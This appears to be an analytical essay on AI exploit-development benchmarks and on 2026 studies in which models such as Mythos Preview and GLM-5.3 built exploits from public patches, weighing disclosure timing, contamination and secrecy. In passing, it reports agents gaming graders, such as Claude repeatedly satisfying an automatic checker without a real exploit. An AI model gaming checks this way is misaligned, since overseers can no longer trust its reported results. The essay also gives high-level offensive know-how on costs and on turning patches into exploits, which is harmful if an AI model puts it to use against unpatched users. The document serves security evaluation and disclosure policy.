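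The paper appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026, with new authors and a slightly different set of 14 flaws. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) reported a success rate of 42%, down from 53%, in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. They had again checked the agents' transcripts by hand, and again withheld the code and prompts because OpenAI had asked them to keep the agents confidential. Nearly two years after Rohlf's post, readers still had to rely on the researchers' assurance that the agents had not looked up the answers. Readers could, however, run their own agents on CVE-Bench, a public set of web flaws from the same university.

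## CyberGym and other public benchmarks of flaws patched months earlier

The Illinois researchers attacked recent flaws and kept most of their evidence private. A more common compromise is to publish the test but use older flaws. Anyone can then rerun it, and most users should have had time to install the fixes, but the risk of contamination is greater.

### Four benchmarks

CyberGym takes its 1,507 flaws from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs to find crashes. The flaws come from 188 projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL, and became public between January 2017 and April 2025. In the main task, the agent receives the unpatched code and a short description of the flaw, and has to produce a proof of concept but not an exploit. AI companies use the benchmark widely, and Wang and colleagues point to results in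 the technical reports for Claude, Kimi and GLM models.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts where CyberGym stops, with a working proof of concept. The agent has to turn it into an exploit that reads a secret the agent cannot access directly. Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, with flaws from CyberGym and the public vulnerability database OSV. Another 185 involve V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and 193 involve the Linux kernel.

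*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses only 41 flaws, all in V8, but measures progress more finely, dividing an attack into 16 steps that range from running the faulty code to making the program execute any code the attacker chooses. The agent gets the patch and up to 300 turns, and V8's usual defences stay on.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), from the Illinois group, is the smallest of the four benchmarks. It contains 40 critical flaws in open-source web applications, taken from the National Vulnerability Database and published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. An agent succeeds if it causes any of eight kinds of damage, such as logging in as the administrator or taking the site offline.

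| Benchmark | Newest flaws | Minimum age of the patch | Material provided | Material held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | April 2025 | Three months | Public data and code, with a proof of concept for each flaw | Proofs of concept for newly found flaws, until a patch exists or 90 days pass |
| ExploitGym | October 2025 or later | None, but a patch must exist | Reusable test environments, with a proof of concept for each flaw | Material on newly found flaws, on the same terms |
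| ExploitBench | 2026 | None, but a patch must exist | Public code, test environments and transcripts of publicly available models | Transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview |
| CVE-Bench | June 2024 | None | Public data and code; each task has a reference exploit | Nothing mentioned |

### When the three months begin

Wang and colleagues write in their ethics statement that every flaw in CyberGym had been patched at least three months before they included it, and that the data therefore pose no immediate risk. "Patched" could mean that the maintainers had fixed the source code, that they had shipped an update, or that users had installed it.

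The researchers identified each fix in the project's source code by searching for the first change after which the original input no longer triggered the flaw. They do not report checking when an update containing that change came out, or how many people installed it. The gap of a few weeks seen with Firefox can be much longer for a component such as FFmpeg, which other companies build into their own products. A Linux fix can take more than three months to reach an Android phone.

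In one version of the same paper's task, the agent also receives the patch, to simulate a period when fixes exist but few people have installed them. The claim of no immediate risk therefore assumes that this period ends within three months, but the researchers did not measure how long it lasts.

The newest flaw became public on 21 April 2025, less than two months before the paper first appeared in June. It meets the rule only if its patch came out well before disclosure, or if "inclusion" means something later than the paper's first release.

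A patch may also fail to fix the flaw completely. CyberGym reports that running the benchmark revealed 18 incomplete patches in 15 projects, and that one of those flaws still affected the latest version of the software. The researchers corrected the benchmark by using the first fully fixed version as the "patched" one. For those flaws, the three months should also start from the full fix.

The other benchmarks set no minimum age. Wang, Schiller and colleagues require only that the original project had fixed the flaw before they included it, so the fix could be a day old. CVE-Bench's selection rules don't mention patches, although its flaws had been public for at least six months when the paper appeared in 2025.

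ExploitBench has the most recent flaws. Three of its 41 have CVE numbers from 2026, which were less than five months old when the paper came out on 15 May. Chrome updates itself, but its JavaScript engine, V8, is also part of Microsoft's Edge browser and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, and each has its own release schedule. Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of a V8 flaw against the version currently in use, even if the flaw already has a patch. The offer makes sense only because a fix can be public before that version contains it.

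Even under the stricter rule described earlier, which counts the waiting period from the update, the wait would have to be longer for components built into other products. Using installation figures would be better still, but few open-source projects can know how many people have updated.

### What the authors publish

CyberGym's release is the easiest to defend, because it contains only proofs of concept, which OSS-Fuzz had already produced. But other people can build on a public benchmark. CyberGym's developers had judged it safe as a test of crashes, and Wang, Schiller and colleagues later used some of its flaws as part of a test of exploits. They rebuilt the programs without the error checks that stop them at the first fault, so that an agent could continue the attack past that point.

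They also had to create some new attack material, because the flaws from OSV came without an input that triggered them. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write one for each flaw and checked the results by hand. For the kernel flaws taken from kernelCTF, a Google programme that collects kernel exploits, they reduced each published exploit to a proof of concept.

Their ethics statement covers previously unknown flaws and techniques, but not transcripts or the exploits that agents built for known flaws. Elsewhere, they warn that skilled attackers could turn an agent's partial attempt into a full exploit, so even transcripts of failed runs carry some risk. ExploitGym's main results came from programs with standard defences switched off, and most of the exploits would have failed against a normally protected system. When the researchers reran the successful tasks with the defences on, Claude Mythos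 Preview's exploits fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21.

ExploitBench keeps those defences on and also publishes the most material. Lee and Brumley released the transcripts of all eight publicly available models they tested, but not those of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. The withheld transcripts are the most dangerous, because Mythos Preview gained full control on 18 of the 41 flaws. The public models did so on only one, when GPT-5.5 ran inside OpenAI's own coding tool. But several public models completed important intermediate steps on ten or more flaws, and their transcripts could save an attacker some work.

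Outsiders can therefore study how the weaker models failed, but they can't check the paper's most striking result in the same way. The authors do not say whether they withheld those transcripts for safety reasons. The paper's "Open Science" appendix, where authors are supposed to list what they share and justify what they do not, contains only the template's instructions. The ethics statement says that patches exist, that the agents worked in isolation and that, as far as the authors could confirm, no new zero-days emerged, but it does not discuss the transcripts.

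CVE-Bench includes a complete exploit for each flaw. Zhu and colleagues based these on published proofs of concept where they could, and otherwise worked from the description and any patch. Some of their exploits may therefore have been the first made public for that flaw. Each flaw took them 5 to 24 hours. In their impact statement, they note that the project relies on public vulnerabilities and exploits, and they invite other researchers to contribute new attack methods. They set no waiting period for these contributions.

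Agents tested on old flaws can also find new ones. In CyberGym, agents trying to reproduce known flaws produced 759 inputs that crashed programs that already had the relevant patch. Thirty-five of those inputs also crashed the latest version, and the researchers traced them to nine previously unknown flaws, which had existed for an average of at least 969 days. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured the secret in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it used a different flaw from the intended one. Some of those flaws may have been public already, since the programs were old versions. Even so, researchers need to check transcripts for new flaws before publishing the transcripts.

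### A study that withheld its exploits

People who use a public benchmark decide for themselves what to release. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) ran ExploitBench in November with two open-weight models, which anyone can download. Agents often gave up with most of their budget unused, so the researchers told them to continue. When an agent kept giving up, the researchers' software restarted it from a summary of its work that labeled any claim that a step was impossible as unproven.

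The model MiMo-V2.6-Pro gained full control on five of the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited in at least one run, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on two. Kang and colleagues state that they used the exploits only for evaluation and are not releasing them, though they plan to release their code.

This division is sensible, but it protects less than it would have a year or two earlier. The benchmark is public and the models are free to download, so once the code is released, an attacker could try to recreate the exploits. MiMo's runs cost an average of $14.56 each, or about $900 for three attempts at each of the 21 flaws. Withholding the exploits still hinders less determined attackers and keeps finished exploits off the web pages that future models learn from.

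### Contamination in ageing benchmarks

Only the CyberGym paper compares results on flaws from before and after the models' training cutoffs, and, as described earlier, it found no significant difference. Without any description of the flaw, GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the whole set and the same share of the flaws from after its cutoff (5 of 142). If the model had been recalling older flaws, it should have done better on them, but five successes are too few to prove much.

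Nobody can repeat that comparison on CyberGym with current models. Wang and colleagues included a model only if more than 50 flaws came after its cutoff, and CyberGym's collection ends in April 2025. The newest cutoff in *Harness or Model?* was 31 January 2026, and CyberGym and CVE-Bench have no flaws from after that date. Of the 35 ExploitBench flaws with CVE numbers, only three have numbers from 2026.

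ExploitGym includes some newer flaws. In one case it describes in detail, GPT-5.4 built an exploit for a V8 flaw reported in October 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model could therefore do at least one such task without having read about the flaw, although the exploit failed when the defences were turned back on. The paper gives no separate success rate for flaws reported after each model's cutoff.

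Wang, Schiller and colleagues argue that contamination is less of a concern because complete exploits for most of the flaws are not widely available. That argument is reasonable for obscure crashes found by OSS-Fuzz, but weaker for the kernelCTF flaws, which come with published exploits and detailed explanations. The researchers blocked general web access and had another AI agent read the transcript of each successful attempt, partly to catch copies of known exploits. That reviewer would see an agent open a web page, but might not recognise an exploit that the model reproduced from its training data.

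Lee and Brumley acknowledge that write-ups of their flaws exist and that a model could remember them. They tell each agent that it has no prior knowledge of any vulnerability and should ignore anything it thinks it knows, but this can't make a model forget. As a stronger safeguard, they run each submission three times with different memory layouts, which defeats an exploit with fixed memory addresses copied from an article. An audit found 429 submissions with such addresses, and none earned credit. But a well-written public exploit adapts to a new layout, so a model that remembered one could still pass. Lee and Brumley say they saw models recall general techniques rather than whole exploits, and they do not claim to have ruled out memorisation.

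Publishing ExploitBench's transcripts on the web adds another source of contamination, because they may enter the training data of later models. ExploitBench also presents its automatic scoring as suitable for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. It reserves no flaws for testing alone, so a developer who followed that suggestion would train a model on the same flaws used to test it.

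### What the scores still show

The older benchmarks became less informative as models improved. In 2025, the best result in the CyberGym paper was 22%, from GPT-5 on a sample of the tasks. Anthropic reported that when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure the model's ability. In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, wrote that scores on many of the tests used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 had been close to the maximum, while ExploitBench and ExploitGym still showed large gaps between the two models.

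In ExploitGym's May 2026 results, Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120, GPT-5.4 solved 54, and no other model solved more than 15. Across all runs, including some with a longer time limit, the models solved 239 different tasks. Some of the remaining flaws may be impossible to exploit, so it is unclear how many more tasks can be solved.

ExploitBench separated the models even more sharply in May, but the gap soon narrowed. In August the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) launched GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. A September analysis from Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reported that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Mythos Preview. The six-attempt difference could be chance, so the benchmark no longer clearly separates these two models. Both failed most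 of the time, which leaves room to measure stronger models.

Anthropic's success rates are not directly comparable with those from May because the set-ups probably differed. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 14% of the September attempts, whereas Lee and Brumley's figures imply at least 28 successes in 123 runs, or 23%.

GLM-5.3 also beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Either contamination or real strength in finding bugs could explain these uneven results. Z.ai says the model is better at finding and confirming flaws than at exploiting them.

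GLM-5.3's progress on ExploitBench is similarly hard to interpret. KrASIA reports that it scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, although both versions share the same base model. The gain therefore came from later training, which Z.ai describes as expanded reinforcement learning rather than dedicated cybersecurity training. ExploitBench had been public for three months when GLM-5.3 came out. There is no evidence that Z.ai trained on it, but the score alone cannot rule that out.

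## Anthropic's June 2026 tests on Firefox and Windows patches

In late 2025, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 came close to solving all of the CyberGym benchmark, so the company built a harder test from past Firefox flaws. Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of them, but Anthropic could not tell how far to trust that result because the training data might have included some of the flaws. In a study published on 8 June 2026, Xiao and colleagues instead used patches from January to March 2026. They tested Anthropic's public models with their safeguards off, along with Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use.

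### Eighteen Firefox patches

The Firefox flaws were all in SpiderMonkey, the engine that runs JavaScript in the browser and is usually the first target in an attack on Firefox. Fifteen of the fixes came out in Firefox 148 and three in Firefox 149. Each agent worked on an isolated machine with a command line, a text editor and no internet access. It received the public code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating and two copies of the engine, one from the release before the fix and one from the release with it.

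Xiao and colleagues withheld the advisory text, the original reporter's crashing input and everything else in Mozilla's private bug report. They also removed the maintainers' regression test, a small program that checks whether a flaw is still fixed and can therefore show how to trigger it.

Each model had three attempts at a proof of concept for each flaw. If it succeeded, it had three more to turn its fastest proof of concept into an exploit. Mythos Preview produced 14 proofs of concept and 8 exploits. It was also much more reliable than the others. When the researchers repeated the proof-of-concept stage 50 times per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one.

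These exploits would not have taken over a Firefox user's computer by themselves, because the tests ran SpiderMonkey as a standalone program, without the browser's sandbox. In Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla had likewise said that attackers would have had to combine an earlier batch of flaws with other vulnerabilities.

### Twenty-one Windows patches

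Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, so an attacker has to work out what a patch changed by comparing the compiled programs. Xiao and colleagues gave the agents what an attacker could have had on the day of the patch, including both versions of the program, Microsoft's public labels for its functions, a rough reconstruction of the source code and a list of the functions that had changed. This time the agents also received the advisory.

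The 21 flaws were all in the Windows kernel and let an ordinary user gain full control of a machine. An attacker would first need another way to run a program on it. Mythos Preview produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary account full control. Opus 4.8, the best of the public models, came close several times but never completed an exploit.

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview's first success | All its successes | Cost for Mythos Preview |
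|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox proofs of concept (18 flaws) | 11 | 14 | 12 minutes | About 3 hours | Not published |
| Firefox exploits | 2 | 8 | Just under 1 hour | About 12 hours | Not published |
| Windows proofs of concept (21 flaws) | 15 | 18 | 31 minutes | Under 6 hours | About $2,200 |
| Windows exploits | 0 | 8 | Not stated | About 5.7 hours | $15,700 |

The 5.7-hour figure for the slowest Windows exploit comes from Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). The reported times understate how long the work would take one person with one agent. Each is the fastest of three attempts, and each flaw is timed separately, so matching them would mean running dozens of agents at once. The times also exclude about two hours spent preparing the Windows files.

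Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator could turn a month's patches into exploits "in a single afternoon" without specialist knowledge. This somewhat overstates the results, because 13 of the 21 Windows flaws yielded no exploit and the study did not test novices.

The $15,700 is about $2,000 per exploit. If it covers all the attempts, including failures, the cost was about $750 for each of the 21 flaws tried, 8 of which were successfully exploited. An attacker who needed one particular flaw might therefore pay $750 without getting an exploit.

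### Dates and training cutoffs

Xiao and colleagues state that the Windows flaws came after the knowledge cutoffs of all the models they tested, but the margin may have been small. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a May post by the same team, gives 1 January 2026 as the latest cutoff among the models in one of its tests. If that date also holds for the June models, Microsoft's January patches came out 12 days after the cutoff, less than half the margin in *Harness or Model?*. A short margin matters less for Windows than for open-source software, because Windows fixes normally become public only with the update.

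The June post doesn't mention knowledge cutoffs in its account of the Firefox test, although Axios reported that both sets of flaws were newer than the models' knowledge. The dates make that plausible. The fix for the first flaw that Mythos Preview exploited became public 18 days before Firefox 148 came out, or around 6 February.

### How the graders ruled out cheating

An agent may look for an easier way to get credit for an exploit. In the earlier Firefox work, Ben Asher and colleagues had to strengthen their automatic checker several times because Claude kept finding ways to satisfy it without a real exploit. An agent can also succeed by attacking the wrong flaw, as Mythos Preview sometimes did in ExploitGym.

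For Firefox, a proof of concept had to crash the unpatched version but not the patched one, as in CyberGym. To test an exploit, the grader put a random secret in a file that JavaScript code should be unable to read. The exploit had to obtain the secret from the unpatched engine and fail against the patched one. Because the secret was random, an agent could not write it into the exploit in advance.

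Comparing the two versions rules out flaws that were still unfixed in the newer one. It can't distinguish between two flaws that Mozilla fixed in the same release, since an exploit for either would work on the old version and fail on the new one. Xiao and colleagues dealt with duplicates by having a language model compare the exploits and inspecting them by hand.

The Windows grader rebuilt each submission from source code and ran it from an ordinary account on a fresh machine the agent had never touched. It checked which user was running the program before and after the attack, and attached a new random code to each run so that the agent could not print a fake answer. A second language model then read the transcript and the exploit's source code and ran the attack again. It looked for tricks such as replacing the command that reports the user's name, and checked that the attack used the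 assigned flaw.

These checks are careful, but the last one depends on a model's judgement. The post does not mention running the Windows exploits against the patched system, which would have tested the same point mechanically. Anthropic has not released the transcripts, which would let outsiders check how well the model judged.

### How old the flaws were at publication

| Flaws | Users could install the fix from | Age of the update on 8 June 2026 |
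|---|---|---|
| Windows, January patches | 13 January | 146 days |
| Windows, February patches | 10 February | 118 days |
| 15 Firefox flaws | 24 February | 104 days |
| 3 Firefox flaws | 24 March | 76 days |

The three newest Firefox fixes met the study's 90-day minimum only because the study counted from when each fix appeared in Mozilla's source code, not from when users received the update. If the count ran until publication, those fixes must have been public by 10 March, two weeks before Firefox 149 came out. If it ended when the tests began, they were public even earlier.

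The post gives no reason for the 90 days and states no minimum age for the Windows flaws. If the aim was to protect users, the count would more naturally have started from the update. The team may have borrowed the number from the traditional deadline for vendors. All four groups were also well past the roughly 45 days that Anthropic at the time waited after a patch for flaws it had discovered itself. Some of the Firefox flaws may have fallen under Anthropic's disclosure policy, since Firefox 148 fixed flaws that Claude had found in the same engine.

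Whether 76 days is long enough depends on how quickly people update. Firefox downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart to install them, so most users had probably installed version 149 by June. For Windows, Xiao and colleagues cite Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating company computers. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's enrolled devices, and forces a restart on day 11. The February patches were more than ten times that old. But Xiao and colleagues also warn about medical devices and industrial control systems that owners can update only at fixed times, and some of those could still be unpatched after several months.

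Mythos Preview developed exploits much faster than these patches reached users. The median Firefox fix was public for 19 days before users could install it, and the model needed less than an hour for its first exploit. It finished the last Windows exploit in about six hours, while Autopatch takes a week to reach 90% of devices. Defenders had more time in the older cases that Xiao and colleagues list. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after the patch, and a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant found that 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit.

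Vendors have begun to respond by delivering patches faster. Mozilla moved its small Firefox updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Since May 2026, Microsoft's Autopatch has defaulted to updates that take effect without a restart, and Microsoft says four large companies reached 90% patch coverage in half the time it used to take them. Even half a week would still be much longer than Mythos Preview needed in Anthropic's tests.

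### What Anthropic released in March, April and June

The June post contains success counts, times, the Windows costs and a fairly full description of the set-up. It does not name any of the 39 flaws or include any exploits, transcripts, prompts or test code, and it does not explain these omissions.

Leaving out the names gives only partial protection. Mozilla (2026) lists the flaws fixed in Firefox 148 and the component each one affects, so anyone can find the small group that 15 of the 18 came from. The list does not show which of them Mythos Preview exploited, so an attacker would still have to pay to find that out.

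Anthropic had been much more open three months earlier. Ben Asher and colleagues' account of one Firefox exploit, published ten days after the update, included code that readers could run to trigger the flaw and extracts from the transcript. They noted that the exploit worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's protections. The June Firefox exploits had the same limitation, so a more likely explanation for the greater secrecy is that the model had improved. In March, Opus 4.6 had exploited two flaws in several hundred attempts. By June, Anthropic had 16 exploits, half of which gave full control of Windows.

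The company's first account of Mythos Preview came between the two. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described thousands of serious flaws that the model had found in other people's software. More than 99% of them were still unpatched, and the researchers wrote that disclosing details of those would be irresponsible. They usually left out even the name of the affected program.

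To show what the model could do, Carlini and colleagues published detailed walkthroughs of two Linux exploits for flaws that had had patches for over a year. They judged that the walkthroughs added no risk. But exploiting such old flaws is poor evidence of skill, and they acknowledge that in a few tests on known Linux flaws the model referred to exploit walkthroughs already online. They argue that the two exploits reflect real ability because the model wrote equally sophisticated ones for flaws that nobody knew about. Readers could not check this because those exploits had to be kept secret. The June study has better evidence against memorisation but discloses less of that evidence.

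Carlini and colleagues waited less than a year to explain an attack on the operating system FreeBSD. The patch for that flaw was 12 days old at the time, according to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a blog post hostile to Anthropic. By then, a security firm had publicly exploited the flaw with Opus 4.6.

### Proving possession without disclosure

Carlini and colleagues recognised that the secrecy made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they used hash commitments, which make it possible to prove later that a document existed on a certain date without revealing it now.

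A hash, as described earlier, is a short code computed from a document, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. If *m* is the report of a flaw, Anthropic computes

*h* = SHA3-224(*m*),

where SHA3-224 is a public standard that produces a code of 224 bits, and publishes only *h*. Once the flaw is safe to discuss, it publishes *m*. If the hash of *m* matches the *h* that has been online all along, Anthropic had exactly that document when it published the hash.

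This works because nobody knows a practical way to run the function backwards, so *h* does not reveal *m*. Anthropic also can't swap in a different report later, because it would have to prepare two documents with the same hash beforehand, which would take roughly 2¹¹² attempts, more than any computer could make. The document must be hard to guess, as a long technical report is. If *m* were just a CVE number, an outsider could hash every number in the catalogue and look for a match.

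The April post contains 15 hashes, including those for documents on two browser exploits and a phone lock-screen bypass. Anthropic promised to publish the documents once disclosure was complete, at most 135 days after reporting each flaw to the maintainers. Carlini and colleagues point out that a hash proves nothing about the contents of a file, which could even be empty. Until a document is published, readers have to take the company's word that it describes a real flaw.

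In May, Anthropic extended the method to a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November. Each hash covers the description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, a hash of the proof of concept and other details listed in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The company never removes a hash. Without that rule, it could commit to many doubtful findings and later show only the ones that proved correct.

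The ledger has weaknesses as evidence. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and says it can be earlier than the day the hash was computed or first listed. Only an independently saved copy of the page would prove the date. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the ledger for the security company VulnCheck about five months into the programme. He counted 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones, while the dashboard reported 421 patches. A withdrawal does not always mean a false alarm, because editing a report also creates a new hash and retires the old one. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, outsiders see only the hash and a date, so they cannot tell why it was withdrawn.

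Bruce Schneier raised the broader objection in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), which discusses the programme that gives companies access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. He found something "fishy" in Anthropic's figures and called its refusal to release details a big problem. Hashes address part of that complaint, but only after the documents are published.

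The June post has no hashes. Anthropic could have used them to commit to the list of flaws, the 16 exploits and their transcripts with almost no effort and without helping attackers. It could then release all of them after 24 March 2027 under the standard of the April walkthroughs, which required a patch to be more than a year old.

### If anyone can rebuild the exploit

The June results add a dollar figure to the earlier argument that an attacker with a capable agent can work from the patch alone. If a Windows exploit costs about $2,000 to rebuild, keeping a finished one secret does little to protect potential victims. Xiao and colleagues come close to this view when they write that the remaining barrier is "just a few thousand dollars and API access" (paid access to the model). Secrecy still prevents other researchers from checking the work or learning from it.

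The FreeBSD flaw shows that secrecy can give little protection. According to flyingpenguin, the patch appeared on 26 March, and a public exploit that an outside team made with Opus 4.6 followed on 29 March, nine days before Anthropic described its own. The team had to guide Opus 4.6, whereas Mythos Preview worked alone, but the team did not need anything Anthropic was withholding.

The usual reply is that cost, skill and access to models still stop some attackers, but cost is the weakest of these barriers. A criminal group can easily afford $2,000, though a teenager or a casual vandal may not want to risk it on an attempt that could fail. Each attacker who rebuilds an exploit also has to pay for it, while anyone can use a published one for free.

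Skill matters more, but it is hard to say how much. Someone still had to build the test machines, prepare the Windows files and run the agents. Xiao and colleagues add that a real attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Those engineers worked at the company that made the model and may have used their colleagues' tools, so an outsider might have more difficulty getting an exploit.

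Access to a capable model was the most effective barrier in June 2026. None of the public Claude models produced a Windows exploit, even with their safeguards switched off, so the $2,000 price applied only to people who could use Mythos Preview. Publishing the eight Windows exploits would have given everyone else what Anthropic's public models had failed to make.

That barrier was already imperfect. In April a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos Preview without permission, according to The Next Web, which cited Bloomberg. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them had links to an Anthropic supplier. Anthropic later gave access to 150 more organisations, and an account could leak from any of them. Security teams can now apply for its strongest models through three levels of access (Anthropic, 2026).

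Restrictions by one company also lose their effect when others release similar models. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. By September, the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and in October Epoch AI tested open-weight models against current Firefox releases. Anyone who downloads such a model can use it without approval and try to remove its safeguards. The case for withholding the June exploits was strong when the study appeared, but each such release weakens it, even for computers that still lack the patches.

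## Epoch AI's October 2026 tests on current Firefox releases

Anthropic waited until its Firefox fixes were at least 90 days old, whereas Epoch AI attacked flaws whose fixes were already in the public source code but had not yet reached the standard version of Firefox. Even people who install every update on the first day are vulnerable to such a flaw until an update includes the fix.

At the end of October 2026, Ament, Edelman and Barry reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to break into six Firefox versions in a row.

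### Six versions in 40 days

The agent had to build a web page that reads a file on a visitor's computer and sends it to the attacker as soon as the page opens. A criminal could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in. The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, so they gave the agent little help. It received the Firefox version, a few simple tools and all information public on the day that version came out, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German account of the full report. The first instruction was to look for fixes that had not reached the stable release. After that, the agent worked alone for up to 48 hours per attempt.

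Mozilla describes security fixes as ordinary improvements when it adds them to the source code, so that they don't stand out. GLM-5.3 still identified them and chose which flaws to attack. In its June tests, by contrast, Anthropic supplied the fix and used only the browser's JavaScript engine.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against versions 156.0, 156.0.1, 157.0, 157.0.1, 158.0 and 158.0.1, the current releases from 17 September to 26 October. Its fastest attempt took about 12 hours. On average, each version was current for just under a week. An attacker who started on release day and needed the full 48 hours would therefore have had four or five days to attack people running the newest Firefox.

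The model could hardly have memorised the answers. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and delayed the public release by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The first Firefox version in the test came out in mid-September. The test environment was also offline, so the agent could not look the answers up during a run. To get a test this clean, Epoch gave up the waiting period altogether and ran the tests before users could install a fix.

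Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Epoch spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building the offline environment and preliminary testing. The six successful attacks account for only about $6,000 of that. A criminal could avoid some of the remaining expense, because attacking today's Firefox does not require reconstructing what was public on an earlier date. But part of the money probably went on learning how to set up and instruct the agent, which an unsophisticated attacker would also have to learn. Ament and colleagues do not report in their summary what share of attempts failed, so it is hard to tell how often an attacker would have to pay for another attempt.

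### The unpublished flaw

Firefox runs the code of websites in a sandbox, a process with little access to the rest of the computer. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over that process and another to get out of it. GLM-5.3 ran into this barrier in one attempt. It used an upcoming fix to gain partial control of the browser, but needed several more stages to get past Firefox's protections and reach the file.

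In the most recent versions, every successful attack combined a flaw that had a public fix with one that nobody had published. A test built around known flaws therefore turned up a zero-day. According to KIberblick, the model found this flaw again on its own in every attempt. Ament and colleagues do not specify which of the six versions they consider most recent. Their wording suggests that flaws with public fixes were enough for at least some attacks on the earlier versions.

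Epoch had a flaw to report, which researchers testing N-days normally do not. It told Mozilla, which fixed the flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Until then, Epoch had a working attack on the current version of a browser with about 200 million users, who could protect themselves only by switching browsers.

Researchers usually check that an exploit works on the unpatched program and fails on the patched one. This check would not have revealed the zero-day, because an attack that needs both a known and an unknown flaw fails once the known flaw is fixed. Such an attack looks like an ordinary N-day exploit, although the part that uses the unknown flaw would still work on the patched version. Researchers have to study the exploit or the transcript to notice. If they don't, they may publish a zero-day while believing that every flaw involved is already known.

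Ament and colleagues advise developers to assume that attackers can and will use any published fix against the current release. On the latest versions, though, the published fixes were not enough, and the agent also needed the unpublished flaw. It is unknown whether similar attacks work on Firefox 159, but the researchers expect the new patch to make them "at least substantially more difficult". Still, a model that repeatedly finds its own zero-day is more capable than one that can only read patches.

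### What Epoch disclosed

Epoch's summary gives the dates, costs, time limit and a short description of one run. KIberblick adds the version numbers and more about what the agent received. Both link to Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 159, but neither identifies the individual flaws or includes an exploit, a transcript or the prompts. Neither explains what Epoch withheld or why. Exploits for 158.0.1 would still have worked on any computer that had not installed the new version, which is reason enough to keep them private.

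Outsiders can confirm some of the claims without this material. Mozilla's fix is good evidence that the unpublished flaw was real, though it does not show that the model worked without help or that it compromised all six versions. Old Firefox versions, their source code and GLM-5.3 are all free to download, so another team could repeat the experiment, and so could attackers. Having the prompts and test environment would make this easier for both.

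The offline environment protected other people's computers from the agent, but the model seems to have run elsewhere. Ament and colleagues report their spending as API costs and mention several providers, including Z.ai. The agent's work, including the unpublished flaw, therefore probably passed through other companies' servers before Mozilla had a fix. Researchers can avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own machines, if they can afford the hardware.

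### Two days after the fix

The full report came out on 29 October, two days after Firefox 159. No public figure seems to exist for how many people had updated by then. If 90% had, which would be fast for software that needs a restart, about 20 million people would still have been on an older version.

Mozilla keeps its reports on fixed security bugs private until most users have the update (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). Anthropic's policy at the time would have kept the technical details of such a flaw private for about 45 days after the patch, until 11 December. Epoch's summary is consistent with both rules because it reveals that the flaw existed but not how it worked.

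Even that much can help an attacker. Epoch told the public which free model to use, roughly what an attack would cost and that there was a second flaw to find. If a rumour is enough for an agent to find a flaw, as in the argument Schneier relayed, this information would help even more. Publishing it before 27 October would have been hard to defend, even without technical details, because anyone who repeated the experiment would probably have found the same unpublished flaw.

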